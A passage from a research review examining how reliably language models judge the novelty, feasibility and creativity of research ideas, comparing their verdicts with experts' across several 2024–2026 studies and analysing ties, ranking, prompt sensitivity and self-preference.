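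share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the angle in radians. For *r* = 0.35 the result is 61 percent. On this conversion, the upper limit for the three judges is about the level at which conference reviewers agree. The comparison is loose, since the reviewers read whole papers, many of them in computer science, and finished papers seem to be easier to agree about than ideas.

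### What happened to the ties

Bao and colleagues also compared the judges with the scientists on 5,000 pairs of ideas. In each pair, the same scientist had scored both ideas and rated one higher. The judges either scored the ideas separately, with the higher score counting as the preference, or picked the better idea directly. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the scientist's preference.

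| Judge | Separate scores (novelty / feasibility / probability) | Direct comparison (novelty / feasibility / probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 / 36 / 43 | 53 / 58 / 60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 / 40 / 48 | 55 / 56 / 60 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43 / 41 / 55 | 61 / 59 / 61 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's 30 percent on novelty is more likely to reflect ties counted as mistakes than a tendency to pick the less novel idea. Without ties, reversing all its verdicts would make it right 70 percent of the time. Bao and colleagues say that the judges frequently gave both ideas similar or neutral scores. If Gemini tied on 40 percent of the pairs and was right on half of the rest, it would score exactly 30 percent. Counting each tie as half a point would raise that to 50 percent.

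The figures well below 50 percent therefore probably reflect judges failing to choose rather than choosing wrongly. Both outcomes are unhelpful to a laboratory, but a tie does not by itself eliminate the better idea.

Comparing ideas directly removed the ties, and accuracy rose to between 53 and 61 percent. Those figures are not very reliable, because the answers changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas or asked which was worse instead of which was better. A smaller model they trained on scientists' ratings did better than any of the three larger models.

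### What the scientists liked

This test uses the scientists' ratings as the standard, but those ratings varied with how similar an AI idea was to the scientist's own hypothesis. Bao and colleagues measured similarity with the cosine measure described earlier, on which identical texts score 1. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, scientists tended to rate an idea 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Their willingness to adopt the idea was also 0.13 points higher, even after adjusting for these ratings.

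Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption. Its coefficient is the largest, at 1.28 compared with 0.31 for probability, but the units differ. The 1.28 is for a full unit of similarity, roughly the distance from an unrelated idea to an identical one, while the 0.31 is for one point on a nine-point scale. An idea that an author thought one point more probable gained more than twice as much as one that was 0.1 more similar.

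This preference for familiar ideas could be vanity, but some of it could come from knowledge, because the authors had already done their studies and often knew whether their hypotheses had held up. An author whose data supported a hypothesis has good reason to think that a similar one is true. The model judges did not have those results, so some of their disagreement with the authors may come from missing information. Giving the judges the author's own hypotheses helped only a little, but it did not tell them which hypotheses the data had supported.

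Within the same field, the most cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas than the least cited, by about 0.16 points overall and 0.51 points in social science. The two groups' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability did not differ noticeably, so testing a model judge against willingness to adopt partly tests it against highly cited scientists' reluctance. Biologists and medical researchers also gave more weight to probability than social scientists did, which Bao and colleagues suggest is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences.

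Together, the ratings, the similarity measure and the scientists' backgrounds explained about 40 percent of the variation in the scientists' willingness to adopt an idea. So a model judge that reproduced every rating of novelty, feasibility and probability could still often be wrong about which idea a scientist would pursue.

### Ideation Arena

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two proposals instead of rating them on a scale. The 105 judges were computer science researchers, from doctoral students to professors and people in industry, who reported their own areas of expertise. They are called "experts" in the published results, but the doctoral students would count as quasi-experts by this report's definitions.

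The proposals came from 14 language models and two versions each of five research agents, 24 systems in all. A research agent is a program that takes a model through several steps, such as drafting an idea and criticising it. For each task, every system received the titles and abstracts of the papers that a real publication had cited, and had to propose a new method. A researcher working in that area then compared two of the proposals without knowing which systems had written them. The researcher voted on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. They could also answer "tie" or "both bad".

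Fourteen models then judged the pairs, more than 6,000 in all. If the human vote was tied, the model got half a point whatever it answered. The table gives the results in percent.

| Quality | Guessing | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6 | 59.5 (GPT-4o) | 72.6 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| Novelty | 51.3 | 60.0 (GPT-4o) | 68.5 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| Feasibility | 51.7 | 54.9 (OpenAI o3) | 64.6 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
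| Significance | 51.9 | 56.3 (GPT-4o) | 65.7 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| Specificity | 51.1 | 58.8 (GPT-4o) | 69.3 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |

On overall quality, 11 of the 14 judges scored between 62 and 66 percent. On feasibility, only three scored above 60 percent. Chen and colleagues think models have difficulty spotting ideas that sound plausible but rest on weak methods. That may be right, but feasibility was also harder for people to judge. The researchers who voted chose a tie in 18 percent of feasibility votes, compared with 11 percent for overall quality, and agreed with one another slightly less often on feasibility.

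### Do the judges agree with experts better than experts do?

Chen and colleagues report 56.8 percent agreement on overall quality between researchers who judged the same pair. All 14 automated judges score higher, but their scores are not comparable with that figure, so they don't show that even GPT-4o predicts an expert's verdict better than another expert can.

The model and human figures may treat ties differently. A model earns half a point whenever the human vote is a tie. For two researchers, the published description counts ties as half votes for both sides but doesn't specify what happens when one researcher ties and the other chooses. If agreement meant giving the same one of three verdicts, guessing would produce about 41 percent, given how common each verdict was, and 56.8 percent would be further above chance than it looks. The human figure also covers only pairs with more than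 one vote, so the two figures are based on different sets of pairs.

The paper's other measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance and was 0.61 for the same votes. If there were only two verdicts and they were equally common, that alpha would require agreement of about 80 percent. All 14 judges would appear to outperform an expert based on the 56.8 percent figure, but none would based on the alpha. Resolving this would require scoring one researcher's votes against another's with the half-point rule, on the same pairs that the models judged.

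### Length and order

Model judges might also agree with people for a poor reason, such as a shared preference for long proposals. Chen and colleagues checked this with pairs of proposals from systems of similar strength. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which people and model judges chose the longer proposal.

| Quality | Researchers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8 | 58.9 |
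| Novelty | 52.8 | 58.8 |
| Feasibility | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Significance | 55.6 | 62.0 |
| Specificity | 58.7 | 58.1 |

Both the models and the researchers tended to prefer longer proposals. This preference was stronger in the models for novelty and significance, and in the researchers for feasibility. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because a longer proposal can contain the loss functions, datasets and evaluation plans that make an idea specific. The weakest systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a proposal. Always choosing the longer text would have matched the researchers' judgments of overall quality on only about 56 percent of these pairs, so length alone can't explain scores in the sixties.

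To test for order effects, the researchers had 11 of the judges assess 500 pairs twice, with the two proposals swapped the second time. Ten judges kept the same overall verdict for between 71 and 93 percent of the pairs, but GPT-4o did so for only 45 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, because the switched verdicts corrected some errors and introduced others. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate judge, could not be tested for consistency because its original version was no longer available.

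The judges' ranking also changed on the smaller sample. Kimi K2 Thinking, which had scored 65 percent on the full set, came first with 70 percent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 69 to 65. With 500 pairs, a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of three or four points is a weak reason for choosing one model over another.

### Smaller tests with better results

The most favourable results come from researchers who needed a model to judge ideas in their own experiments and checked it against a few people. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding research directions that fit the existing literature but that no current group of researchers is likely to propose. The researchers relied on GPT-5.5 for much of their evaluation and checked it against 50 people recruited online. All 50 had a graduate degree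 and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI or a closely related field, so they could be experts or quasi-experts, depending on their careers.

Fifty people each compared one pair of research reports, with five people judging each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68 percent of the individual verdicts, while two people who judged the same pair agreed 58 percent of the time. These two figures are directly comparable, unlike those from Ideation Arena, because both are based on individual forced choices about the same reports.

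Each pair received five votes, and agreement among the voters was 58 percent. Based on these published numbers, the most any judge could have matched was 72 or 76 percent of the individual verdicts, by siding with the majority every time. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs, and its 68 percent was close to that maximum. However, ten pairs are very few, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 68 percent runs from 54 to 80. The reports also described experiments that an AI system had already carried out, so the people and the model had more information than an idea alone would give them.

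Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write proposals from the titles of research grants. They compared its proposals with reference versions that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from what was publicly known about each funded project. Two researchers, one with more than five years of experience and one with more than 15, judged a sample of 33 pairs. GPT-5.1 agreed with them on originality 72 percent of the time. SciJudge, a specialised model trained to predict citations, agreed with them on likely impact 77 percent of the time.

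The two people agreed with each other on 13 of 15 shared pairs for originality and 12 of 15 for impact, more often than the models agreed with them. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate for impact could be anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent, so the human lead is uncertain too.

Many of these pairs were probably easy to judge. The sampled proposals came from the newly trained model, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 had judged the reference more original than the Qwen model's proposal in about 97 percent of cases, and more original than GPT-4.1's in 88 percent. Agreement between people and a model on such pairs doesn't show that either is good at judging closely matched proposals.

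In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a model to score proposals instead of choosing between them. Their system searches one field for a solution to a problem in another and writes a proposal. Qwen3.6-27B then scores the proposal for novelty and six other qualities, including soundness and impact. The researchers validated these measures through cross-evaluation and manual annotation.

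Whether a scoring judge of this kind can replace an expert depends on how closely experts agree. In the earlier example, two raters' scores correlated at 0.56, and a third person's scores would correlate at 0.63 with their average. To match that third person, a judge would have to order about 72 percent of pairs the same way the average does, by the conversion used above.

### When the scores match but the rankings do not

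A model can also give ideas scores similar to people's but rank them differently. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals on 20 questions in machine learning and natural language processing. The proposals came from 35 student teams, each of which submitted a first version and, a week later, a revised one. Some teams worked with AI and others without. Human reviewers and several models scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and soundness, and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

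GPT-4.1's scores were the closest to the reviewers', but its rankings still differed substantially from theirs. This can happen when most proposals are of similar quality and reviewers give nearly all of them a 3 or a 4. A model that does the same will stay close to the reviewers' scores even if it is very bad at telling which of two proposals is better. For choosing among proposals, the ranking matters more than the scores.

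GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to the teams that had worked with AI, while the human reviewers saw practically no difference. The gap was largest for "broad applicability". Teams with and without AI had worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases, so the higher scores may be due to the AI-assisted writing or to the topics those teams happened to get.

### Why the figures differ so much

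Reported results range from models that do worse than chance to models that agree with experts more than other experts do. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

**Range of quality.** Any judge does better when some of the ideas are plainly worse than others. Ideation Arena shows how much this can matter, because its systems differed enormously. Chen and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and turns a gap in ratings into an expected result:

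expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The top system, GPT-5.1, had a rating of 1,294, and the weakest had 675. The formula predicts that GPT-5.1 would win 97 percent of contests between the two. If all 24 systems met equally often, a judge that read no proposals and always picked the system with the higher final rating would match the researchers about 73 percent of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro Preview did. That figure is a little high because the ratings were calculated from the same votes. Even so, a score of 65 or 70 percent may largely reflect an ability to tell strong systems from weak ones, which wouldn't help someone choose among 50 proposals from equally capable colleagues.

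The ideas in Bao and colleagues' study covered a narrower range. All of them came from language models, each pair addressed the same puzzle, and the scientists' ratings tended to cluster near the middle of the scale. Even an equally good judge would probably get lower figures under these conditions.

**Number of raters.** As the benchmark formula implies, a verdict is easier to match when it combines more people's opinions. In the test by Artiles and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agreed with 68 percent of individuals but with the majority on 80 percent of the pairs, even though the votes and the judge were the same. Bao's team compared their judges with one scientist at a time, so their correlations would probably have been higher if they had averaged several specialists' scores for each idea.

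Models seem to do best in the smallest studies. Ten pairs of reports or 15 shared judgements can show that a model isn't useless as a judge, but not whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than a specialist. The two large studies include thousands of comparisons, so their figures are much more precise, but neither has a clean human benchmark.

Some of the researchers testing model judges had a stake in the results. Artiles and colleagues, Kargupta and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used a model judge to show that their own system produces good ideas, so they had a reason to want the judge to pass. A company that sells research tools funded the Artiles study, and two of the researchers co-founded that company. Liu and colleagues built their system on the same model they used as the judge, so self-preference could have raised its ratings. Other researchers had the opposite incentive.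 Bao and colleagues were introducing their own trained evaluator, which looks better if existing judges look worse, and a new benchmark such as Ideation Arena is of more interest if models have not already mastered it.

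## Which mistakes do model judges make repeatedly?

A model judge's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors raise some ideas' scores and lower others, and another judge would make different ones. A systematic error, or bias, shifts scores for the same kind of idea in the same direction every time. Averaging several judges' scores reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share.

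Suppose that each judge's error has a variance of 1 and that any two judges' errors correlate at *c*. The average of *k* judges then has an error variance of

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

If the judges' errors are unrelated, averaging ten judges reduces the variance from 1 to 0.10. If the correlation between their errors, *c*, is 0.5, ten judges reduce it only to 0.55, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.50. When the same model is run many times, *c* is almost 1. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, gave one story the same score in all 20 runs. Bao and colleagues built the same principle into a simulation of scientific studies that all rely on AI, in which the extra studies that AI makes possible reduce the independent errors but not the shared ones.

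A model's bias changes the order of a ranking when it affects some ideas more than others, for example those with more detail or those that a model wrote. A bias that affects every idea equally, like the two extra points that the imaginary Model X gave, leaves the order the same.

### Scores that cluster

When three model judges rated research hypotheses from 1 to 9, their scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale. Bao and colleagues found that the models rarely gave the very high or very low scores that scientists routinely gave the same ideas. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

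A model judge that scores in whole numbers and rarely goes outside 6 to 7 will produce many ties. Its scores also make a pass mark hard to set, because 6 would accept nearly everything and 8 almost nothing. Clustering doesn't harm a ranking if the small differences are meaningful, since scores of 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 order three ideas as clearly as 2, 5 and 8.

People's scores sometimes cluster too, but not always around the same score. For example, the two students who rated uses for a shoe and a fork gave nearly every answer a 2 out of 5.

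### Novelty where reviewers saw little

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tests whether model judges can recognise an idea that isn't new. Its benchmark, RINoBench, uses reviews of papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 ICLR machine learning conferences. About three expert reviewers had scored each paper's technical and empirical novelty. Schopf and Färber kept the papers whose scores were all within one point of each other, averaged each paper's scores, and sorted the averages into five categories from "not novel" to "highly innovative and novel". A model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained, 277 of them in the test set.

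Seven model judges, the newest of them GPT-5, read each idea along with the titles and abstracts of related work the paper cited. They mostly chose category 3 ("somewhat novel") or 4 ("novel"). None correctly placed any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category, four correctly placed none of the 60 "marginally novel" ideas, and five correctly placed none of the 34 in the top category.

The table compares three of the judges with simple rules that ignore the ideas. The results for the rules are calculated from the number of test ideas in each category. For each category, the F1 score combines the share of a judge's uses of that category that are correct with the share of the category's ideas that it finds. The scores are averages over the five categories, and a perfect score is 100.

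| Judge or rule | Average error, in categories | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 17.2 |
| o3 | 0.93 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.04 | 9.5 |
| Always answer 3 | 0.86 | 9.6 |
| Always answer 4 | 1.03 | 9.1 |
| Pick a category at random | 1.44 | about 18.5 |

GPT-5's average error was less than one category, but always answering 3 would have produced a smaller error. Its F1 score was slightly below the expected score for random picking. Llama 3.3 70B did almost exactly as well as a program that answers 4 every time.

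The reviewers' categories are less precise than their labels suggest. The reviewers read whole papers and scored them on the conference's scales, which combined novelty with significance, and Schopf and Färber added the five descriptions afterwards. An idea in the lowest category therefore had some of the lowest scores, but its reviewers had not necessarily said that every part of it already existed. The model that wrote the summaries also worked partly from the papers' abstracts, in which researchers usually present their work as new. These differences may explain some of the apparent inflation.

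The judges' written explanations were much better than their scores. In a comparison made by GPT-4.1, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90 percent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 percent of their points about what was new. A judge can give most of the right reasons and still choose the wrong category, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the score is right.

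### Generated questions against published ones

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports the sharpest conflict between models and experts over novelty. It studies research questions instead of full ideas. A question doesn't specify a method, so the judge can assess its novelty without also deciding whether a plan would work.

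Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 reference questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed each question from its paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that the paper addressed. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the papers addressed them.

Six models then read the earlier work behind each reference question and proposed five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, how well it addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. A 0 for non-obviousness meant the question was the next experiment any reader would propose, and a 3 meant it took a striking or unexpected angle.

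When the judges scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question beat the reference question on non-obviousness in 45 percent of cases with Gemini as the judge and 43 percent with DeepSeek. Most of the rest were ties. When the judges saw the reference and the five generated questions together, the figures rose to 79 and 53 percent. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that side-by-side comparison amplifies the judges' preference for generated questions. This held for Gemini on all three qualities, but DeepSeek's figure for GPT-5.5 fell from 57 to 51 percent on originality and from 75 to 71 percent on addressing gaps.

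Two experts in the relevant fields then compared the reference with a GPT-5.5 question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They used the same definition of non-obviousness as the models.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

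Expert 1 and Gemini gave the same verdict in only 22 percent of cases. Chance alone would produce about 19 percent agreement, given how often each of them chose each verdict. Agreement was within five percentage points of chance in all four pairings of an expert with a model. It was low because the models and experts leaned in opposite directions overall, not because they judged individual cases in opposite ways. Knowing a model's verdict on a particular case was almost no help in predicting what an expert would prefer.

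The experts didn't agree closely with each other either. They gave the same verdict in 60 percent of cases, compared with the 49 percent expected by chance. Expert 1 preferred the references by 39 cases to 7, a margin far too large to be luck, while Expert 2 preferred them by 28 to 19, which could be luck.

### The effect of choosing the best of five

The models' preference for generated questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how the researchers counted wins. For each case, they compared the judge's highest score for any of GPT-5.5's five questions with its score for the single reference. If the judge scored all six questions at random, with no ties, one of the five generated questions would come first in 5/6 of cases, or 83 percent. Gemini's 82 percent is almost the same, so it doesn't show that Gemini scored the typical GPT-5.5 question above the reference. Ties would complicate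 the calculation, but five questions would still have an advantage over one.

The experts presumably saw only one of the five questions, which the paper calls the "best-of-five" without otherwise explaining how it was picked. In one published example that includes a judge's full ranking, the experts saw the question the judge had ranked highest. If the researchers always chose this way, they would have tended to pick questions that the judge had overrated, because a question can score highest through an error in its favour as well as through its quality.

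Selection could therefore explain much of the models' favorable ratings, but not Expert 1's preference for the reference. An expert who saw no difference in quality would choose the reference about half the time, but Expert 1 chose it in 78 percent of cases. A cleaner test would draw one of the five questions at random and have the experts and the models judge the same pair.

### What the experts meant by "narrow"

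The experts said that many of the generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. One of those papers describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The reference question was how tree search, which AlphaZero uses, could give language models detailed feedback as they learn to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the "entering-king" rule. Both experts preferred the reference question, but both models chose GPT-5.5's.

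Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to detect narrowness by measuring how similar each question was in meaning to the contributions of the earlier papers. They expected narrow questions to be more similar, but among questions based on a single earlier paper, the references had an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.5's questions. A second similarity measure gave 0.54 for the references and 0.46 for GPT-5.5's questions. This is probably because text similarity reflects shared subject matter, while the experts objected to questions that depended on an earlier paper. A question about an obscure shogi rule has little in common with a summary of AlphaZero's main contributions, but nobody would ask it without AlphaZero.

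The researchers then had the two models rate dependence directly, on a *source-boundedness* scale from 0, for a question that addresses a broader problem, to 3, for one that directly tests or modifies the earlier paper's own work. This time the best-of-five rule favoured the generated questions, because the researchers used the least source-bound of the five. Even so, Gemini rated GPT-5.5's best question as more source-bound than the reference in 61 percent of cases and less so in 7 percent. DeepSeek's figures were 48 and 15 percent. The models could detect narrowness when asked about it, but they had not counted it against a question's novelty.

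The new question corrected the models' overall leaning more than it improved their predictions of individual verdicts. In the 50 cases that the experts judged, the question the models chose as less source-bound was the one Expert 1 chose as less obvious 72 to 76 percent of the time. Always choosing the reference would have matched Expert 1 more often, in 78 percent of cases, though Sinhahajari and colleagues treat the models' result as strong agreement. The models matched Expert 2 in 46 to 50 percent of cases, and always choosing the reference would have matched in 56 percent.

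The questions were also narrow partly because the prompt required specific questions and ruled out themes from outside the supplied papers. After the researchers removed these restrictions, the average source-boundedness of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as the references. But Gemini, acting as the judge, also gave the new questions lower scores for originality (down from 2.39 to 1.90) and non-obviousness (down from 1.81 to 1.46). This may be because the scoring guide rewarded framings that were absent from the earlier papers, and a very detailed question nearly always has one.

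Experts agreed that the new questions were broader, but they still preferred the references in 62 and 56 percent of 50 new cases, so narrowness is unlikely to be their only objection. The models preferred the generated questions in 50 and 40 percent of these cases. The comparison with the first 50 cases is rough because those questions came from GPT-5.5 and the new ones from Gemini.

Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the prompts told the models to judge novelty only against the supplied papers and to ignore the wider literature. An expert can't easily set aside the rest of the field, and may find a question obvious because colleagues have been asking it for years.

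### Self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own text may actually be better, which would justify a higher rating. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study, linked the bias to models' ability to recognize their own text. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those by people and other models more often than chance, and training that made a model better at this also strengthened its preference for its own summaries.

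In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues tested for a broader preference for AI text. They gave models two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models tended to choose the option with the AI-written description. A judge can show this preference without recognising AI writing. If it rewards varied vocabulary in stories or length in research proposals, it will favour whichever author's text has more of that quality.

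Liu and colleagues tried to separate self-preference from quality and from general leniency. Five models scored research proposals from several systems, some of which ran on a model from the same family as one of the judges. The measure works as follows:

excess self-preference = (judge's score for its own family − other judges' average for the same system) − (judge's average difference from the other judges across all systems)

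Suppose a judge gives its own family's proposals 80 points and the other judges give them 74. If the judge typically scores proposals 5 points higher than the others do, only 1 point of the 6-point difference is self-preference.

By this measure, Qwen3.6-27B had negligible bias, and less than Claude Opus 4.8. This partly answers the concern that Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B both to run their system and to judge it. But the measure compares models only with other models, so it would show no bias if all five judges overrated AI-written proposals by the same amount.

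RQ-Bench also found little evidence that models favour their own work. Gemini and DeepSeek both rated GPT-5.5's questions above those from their own families. Gemini had worded the reference questions, so a bias towards its own phrasing would have raised the scores of those questions, not GPT-5.5's.

In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues looked for self-preference on a simpler task. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each proposed 15 uses for each of five objects, such as a paperclip and a cotton swab. One prompt asked for five common uses and another for five creative ones. A third gave detailed guidance on being creative, followed by rebukes such as "This is your last chance." Each model then scored and ranked all the uses, including its own.

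None of the four models tended to rate its own answers more favourably than the other three did. When the models scored all 60 uses for an object at once, they gave Claude's highly creative uses an average of 4.83 out of 5, with little variation between judges. However, answers were limited to five words, which left little room for a recognisable style, so the result may not extend to research proposals several pages long. All four models also date from 2023 or 2024.

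People may have a similar bias, since the scientists preferred AI ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. A panel of people or models can average out such preferences only to the extent that its members' preferences differ.

### What agreement among models proves

The four models in the alternate uses study also agreed closely with one another. Across all the scoring and ranking tests, the average rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Al Rabeyah and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a similar understanding of creativity and can assess it reliably.

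The correlations are based on a very easy task. For each object, the researchers averaged the results within 12 groups of five uses, one for each combination of author and prompt. A judge then mainly had to notice that "Apply makeup" is a more ordinary use for a cotton swab than "Soundproofing model train wheels". If two judges put the three levels of creativity in the right order but ordered the four authors within each level at random, their rank correlation would average about 0.90. The models' agreement was slightly lower, so it is not evidence that they can distinguish between answers of similar quality.

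The models' rankings also correlated at 0.77 to 0.97 with the researchers' "oracle", a ranking of the three prompts based on the assumption that those designed to elicit more creativity had done so. Nobody in the study rated the answers. A high correlation therefore shows that models can tell which kind of prompt produced an answer, but people might have ranked the answers differently.

Liu and colleagues provide a better test because people scored some of the same kind of material. Their five model judges each correlated with the average of the other four at 0.67 to 0.78 on individual proposals, but the three best correlated with the average of two human experts at only 0.51 to 0.59. The two experts correlated with each other at 0.56, which puts the human agreement benchmark at 0.63.

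Those figures suggest, on a rough check, that the models share something that the experts don't. Correcting for the noise in an average of only two people raises the best judge's correlation from 0.59 to about 0.70. If two judges each correlated at 0.70 with the experts' underlying view and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. The benchmark formula then gives a correlation of 0.62 between one such judge and the average of four others, which is lower than any of the models' actual figures.

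The excess suggests that the judges share habits that the experts don't. This evidence is only tentative, because just 50 proposals had human scores and the two sets of correlations may not cover the same proposals. The judges could also be agreeing on something correct that both experts missed. Bao and colleagues take the more pessimistic view that agreement between models "reflects shared priors more than shared standards".

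Agreement among model judges rules out the possibility that their scores are mostly noise, but it can't establish that they are responding to the right thing. The same is true of people. The novices who rated students' poems had a consistent view as a group, but it differed from the poets' view.

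## Can better prompts, literature search or training close the gap?

Most of the judges described so far worked from a single prompt, so a poor result might reflect the prompt's wording rather than the model. Researchers have tried to bring judges' ratings closer to people's by rewriting the instructions, supplying related papers, allowing more reasoning, showing rated examples, and training on people's ratings. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and conditions one at a time on the same ideas, which isolates the effect of each change.

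### Labels from reviewers' own words

The ideas came from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the papers' reviews for passages that explicitly called a contribution new or unoriginal. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth for its research area. A paper counted as not novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, the conference rejected it, and its rating was in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 that were not novel. The judges read only the abstracts, without results or comparisons with rival methods.

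In the human-only set, the judges had to tell these two groups apart. In the mixed set, 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the 145 unoriginal papers. Sonnet received only the name of a research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. The researchers assumed that each of its ideas was less novel than the paper it was paired with.

The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers needed models whose training had ended before the submission deadline, so none is among the strongest models of December 2026. For single scoring, each judge decided in three separate calls whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the majority answer counted. For pairwise comparison, each judge made six calls, three with each idea first. An even split counted as a tie, so a judge that always picked whichever idea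 came first would tie on every pair.

The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. The judges reasoned at high effort and had no access to the literature. With this set-up, Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel") of 80.5 on the human-only set and 88.9 on the mixed set. The other five judges scored between 61 and 78.

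Opus 4.6's result is far better than any result on RINoBench, where GPT-5 did no better than picking at random. But RINoBench had five categories, including the middling ones, while these papers came from the two extremes. The papers also differed in overall quality, so a judge could do well on the human-only set by recognising good papers rather than novel ones.

### One sentence about reviewers

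The largest effects came from small changes to the pairwise prompt. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. A third said reviewers had found one idea *more* novel than the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the mixed set for which each judge chose the human paper, with ties counting as half.

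| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers found one novel | Which is novel? | Reviewers found one more novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 66 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72 | 96 | 77 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67 | 83 | 60 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 84 | 78 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 95 | 46 | 63 |

GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 55.8 percent of the pairs depending on whether the prompt mentioned the reviewers. At least one of the two verdicts on each of these pairs must be wrong, even if some of the labels are wrong too.

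GPT-5.4's 46 percent is close to chance. The published figures imply that it chose the human paper in 63 pairs and the generated idea in 76, with 15 ties, which doesn't show a preference for the generated ideas. Yet when it judged the ideas one at a time with the standard prompt, it rejected all 154 generated ideas.

The sentence mentioning reviewers probably doesn't make a model a better judge of novelty, because on the human-only set it changed no judge's score by more than 1.3 points. In the mixed set, only the human papers had ever had reviewers, so the sentence may have prompted the judges to look for the idea that resembled a real conference paper. Opus 4.6's perfect score may show that it can recognise one. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, to remove differences in style, and the sentence still helped every judge. But a common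 format doesn't hide how specific a method is, and real papers tend to have specific methods.

The choice of prompt can also decide which of two idea-generating systems looks better. When Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas by Opus 4.5 with its own, it preferred Opus's in 38 percent of pairs with the standard prompt and in 67 percent when the prompt included the sentence about reviewers. Ties counted as no win for Opus, so some of the increase may come from Sonnet recording fewer ties. The three GPT judges' figures changed much less on this task, by at most 7 percentage points.

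Earlier models had similar problems. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether solutions to practical problems using everyday objects were conventional, and also whether they were unconventional. About 20 percent of the evaluations contradicted each other. Repeating an evaluation three times gave consistent results in only 40 percent of cases. The models also agreed poorly with conference reviewers on how much a paper contributed. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the reviewers' was 0.23, for GPT-4o.

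### Stricter and more lenient judges

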